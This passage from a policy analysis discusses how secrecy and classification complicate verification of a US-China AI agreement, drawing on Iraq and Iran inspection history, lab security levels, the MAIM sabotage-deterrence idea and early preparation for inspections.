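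Daley fears that an AI agreement could get stuck in a cycle. Security officials would restrict access because they fear spying, and the restrictions would leave doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement would then use this doubt to demand more access, which would make spying easier. Better analysis can add to the risk of spying, because software that detects a forbidden training run may also reveal a laboratory's research schedule from its power use and chip failures. The host therefore has to consider what a rival might infer from the same data years later.

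Classification also makes a refusal harder to interpret. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that the host is cheating, and that a cheating host would refuse her access to a certain room 90% of the time. If an honest host would refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises her estimate to 69%. If secrecy rules would make an honest host refuse 80% of the time, a refusal raises it only to 22%. A cheating host can then use the rules as an excuse. But if the inspector does not know how strict the rules are, she may wrongly conclude that an honest host is probably cheating.

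American officials made that second mistake in Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, although he planned to restart them once sanctions ended. He still obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office that protected him. Inspectors had good reason to visit that office because it was also responsible for concealing the weapons programmes. Meanwhile the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Some American analysts suggested that he might be protecting himself, but senior officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. This misreading is well documented. Coe and Vaynman also believe that the war of 2003 would not have happened without this trade-off, which is a strong claim about a war that had several causes.

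A classified programme also gives a state a respectable reason for having undeclared sites. If spies find a large hall of chips that is not on the host's list, the host can say that the hall is used for secret military work that nobody may discuss. The two governments could exempt such sites, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did in practice. The deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where explosives tests had reportedly taken place. Coe and Vaynman defend this, arguing that Iran might have rejected anything stricter.

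An exemption for military AI would have to be small. Using the chips and cap from the previous section's inspection example, a secret site with 20,000 chips could exceed the cap in about 145 days, while one with 2,000 chips would need about four years. The two governments would still have to confirm the size of the exempt site, perhaps by counting the chips before they went in.

Harack and colleagues assumed from the start that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover even that. They still concluded that states could eventually verify rules on data centres, though not detailed rules on AI in weapons. If they are right, classification makes verification slower and more expensive but not impossible. But their methods do not help if the host's security officials refuse to admit the equipment they depend on.

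Secrecy can also frighten the other side into acting before any talks begin. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider an American project that gathers the best researchers in a desert compound to build superintelligence. China could see the compound by satellite but would not know how close the project was to success. They expect that China would try to stop the project rather than wait for the result.

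### How classification could help

An agreement binds governments, but an ordinary American company could still refuse the inspectors. If the state controls the laboratory, the government that signed the agreement can carry it out. This advantage comes from control rather than secrecy, so a law requiring companies to admit treaty inspectors would give the government the same authority without classifying anything.

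Strict security, such as the SL5 draft's single-facility rule, could also make inspection easier by concentrating the work at fewer sites. Inspectors who can make four visits a year could see every site if there were four, but only a fifth of them if there were twenty. But a large site holds more secrets, so each visit exposes more of them. A laboratory could concentrate its work, and so make inspection easier, without legal classification.

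The best argument on this side is that good security makes an agreement more valuable to an honest host by making models harder to steal. Inspectors who count chips can detect a large training run, but a state that steals a finished model does not need one. Suppose two governments agree to stop at a certain level of capability, and one already has a stronger model that it promises not to use. If the other government or a criminal group steals a copy, the limit has failed even though every chip count is correct. In the example, if better security raised the agreement's value to the host from 8 to 10, the host could accept access whose harm it rated at 9.

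Security could also improve America's bargaining position. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials in the Cold War wanted inspections partly because the Soviet Union could already learn a great deal about the United States from its open society, so it had less to gain from a formal exchange. Leaks at American laboratories may put China in the same position today, and closing them would give China a reason to trade access to its own laboratories for access to American ones. But both states could then know less about each other and need more intrusive inspections to compensate.

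In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that the United States should extend its lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations, while speeding up work on verification. Amodei similarly combines his call for a slower pace with stronger protection against theft. Neither proposal requires legal classification. Fist and colleagues even want companies to publish more about how AI is progressing, because leading companies in both countries probably already understand most of the general technical measures, though they would keep some recent breakthroughs private.

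Their distinction is also a reason to keep any secrecy law for AI narrow. A law as broad as the one for nuclear weapons would hide figures that the agreement needs and that China might already be able to estimate.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors, including former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, think rivals will restrain each other without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals might begin by spying and then secretly damage training runs. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

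Hendrycks and colleagues therefore oppose the strictest kind of security. They argue that protecting AI secrets from the most capable states would take years of extreme effort, cause American companies to lose many of their foreign researchers, and might still fail. It would also make sabotage more likely, because a rival that could no longer see or disrupt a project might fear the worst. They would protect model weights from terrorists and rogue insiders but accept that a superpower might obtain them. They compare this to the 1972 treaty on missile defence, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain vulnerable to each other, and suggest a similar understanding not to fortify large data centres.

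Hendrycks and colleagues also think the threat of sabotage would help inspectors gain access. A state could demand to see a rival's data centre and warn that it would otherwise assume the worst. The host might agree in order to protect its ordinary commercial AI services from attack. To limit what the visitors learn, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine the code on site and report only whether the project complies. They call this idea speculative, and one difficulty is that each side would have to trust the system.

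*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also considers mutual threats of sabotage a possible default. The threats alone might persuade states to avoid provocative projects, but states might also carry them out and escalate from cyberattacks to destroying data centres or chip supplies.

Coe and Vaynman's work suggests another objection. An inspector who learns where the cooling pipes run or which supplier provides the chips also learns how to sabotage the site. The more seriously a host takes the threat of attack, the more it has to fear from an inspection. Iraq was in this position because the country demanding inspections was also trying to overthrow its government. In the example, the threat might raise the agreement's value to the host from 8 to 12, because a deal would prevent an attack. If it also raised the harm from the necessary access from 6 to 13, the host would still refuse.

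Secret sabotage is also a poor way to send a warning. Large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider useful cover for an attack. But sabotage does not deter a victim that blames a software bug, and a state that wrongly suspects a rival may retaliate over an ordinary failure. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make their intentions and the steps of escalation clear in advance. That would reduce the danger of a mistake, although a state that has announced its readiness to attack will probably get the blame for many failures it did not cause.

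### Security first or inspection first?

Governments that expect to want inspections can plan for them while tightening security, or tighten security now and negotiate exceptions later. Waiting has some advantages. Nobody knows what a future agreement will limit, and equipment designed to check training could become less useful if models improve mainly by doing more computation when they answer a question. Any provision for inspectors could also give thieves a way in. A government that seems too eager for an agreement may also have to make concessions elsewhere to get one, as Weisiger warns about nuclear talks.

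An architect can add a separate entrance, a power meter outside the secured rooms or space for a jointly built checking computer fairly cheaply before construction. Making the same changes once the site is running could cost much more, because it would mean opening shielded rooms, stopping valuable machines and accrediting the rooms again.

When the host pays to prepare a building for inspection can decide whether a deal is possible. In the example, the host gains 2 by granting access to job logs and sampled re-running. If adapting a finished building would cost 3, the host will refuse. If the host had spent 1 on the same provisions during construction, that money would already be gone when negotiations began, so it would still gain 2 by agreeing. Spending 1 early to avoid spending 3 later pays off on average if the chance of an agreement is more than one in three.

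Laws can take even longer to change than buildings. American nuclear secrecy law went 48 years without a provision for sharing secrets to verify a treaty. Congress could write an exception for inspectors into any AI secrecy law from the start, though no president would be obliged to use it.

Some evidence cannot be recovered if it is not recorded at the time. A laboratory cannot commit to a training run's checkpoints after the run has finished, and a power meter installed in June cannot measure power use in May.

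Daley wants scientists from both sides to test verification methods before governments commit themselves to treaty positions. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, whose members spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. Rounds of testing for AI would need to be much shorter, perhaps starting with separate national exercises. One aim would be to let the host check exactly what a monitoring device has collected, kept and passed on. Harack and colleagues also expect early research and policy to reduce both the cost of verification and the security concerns about it. Fist and colleagues say their own plan for slowing the riskiest research will be impossible to carry out unless preparations begin now.

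Much of this preparation does not require admitting a foreigner or revealing a secret. A laboratory can start making cryptographic commitments to its training records now and deposit those commitments with a body that both governments trust. It would not have to show an inspector the records until the two governments had agreed on a test.
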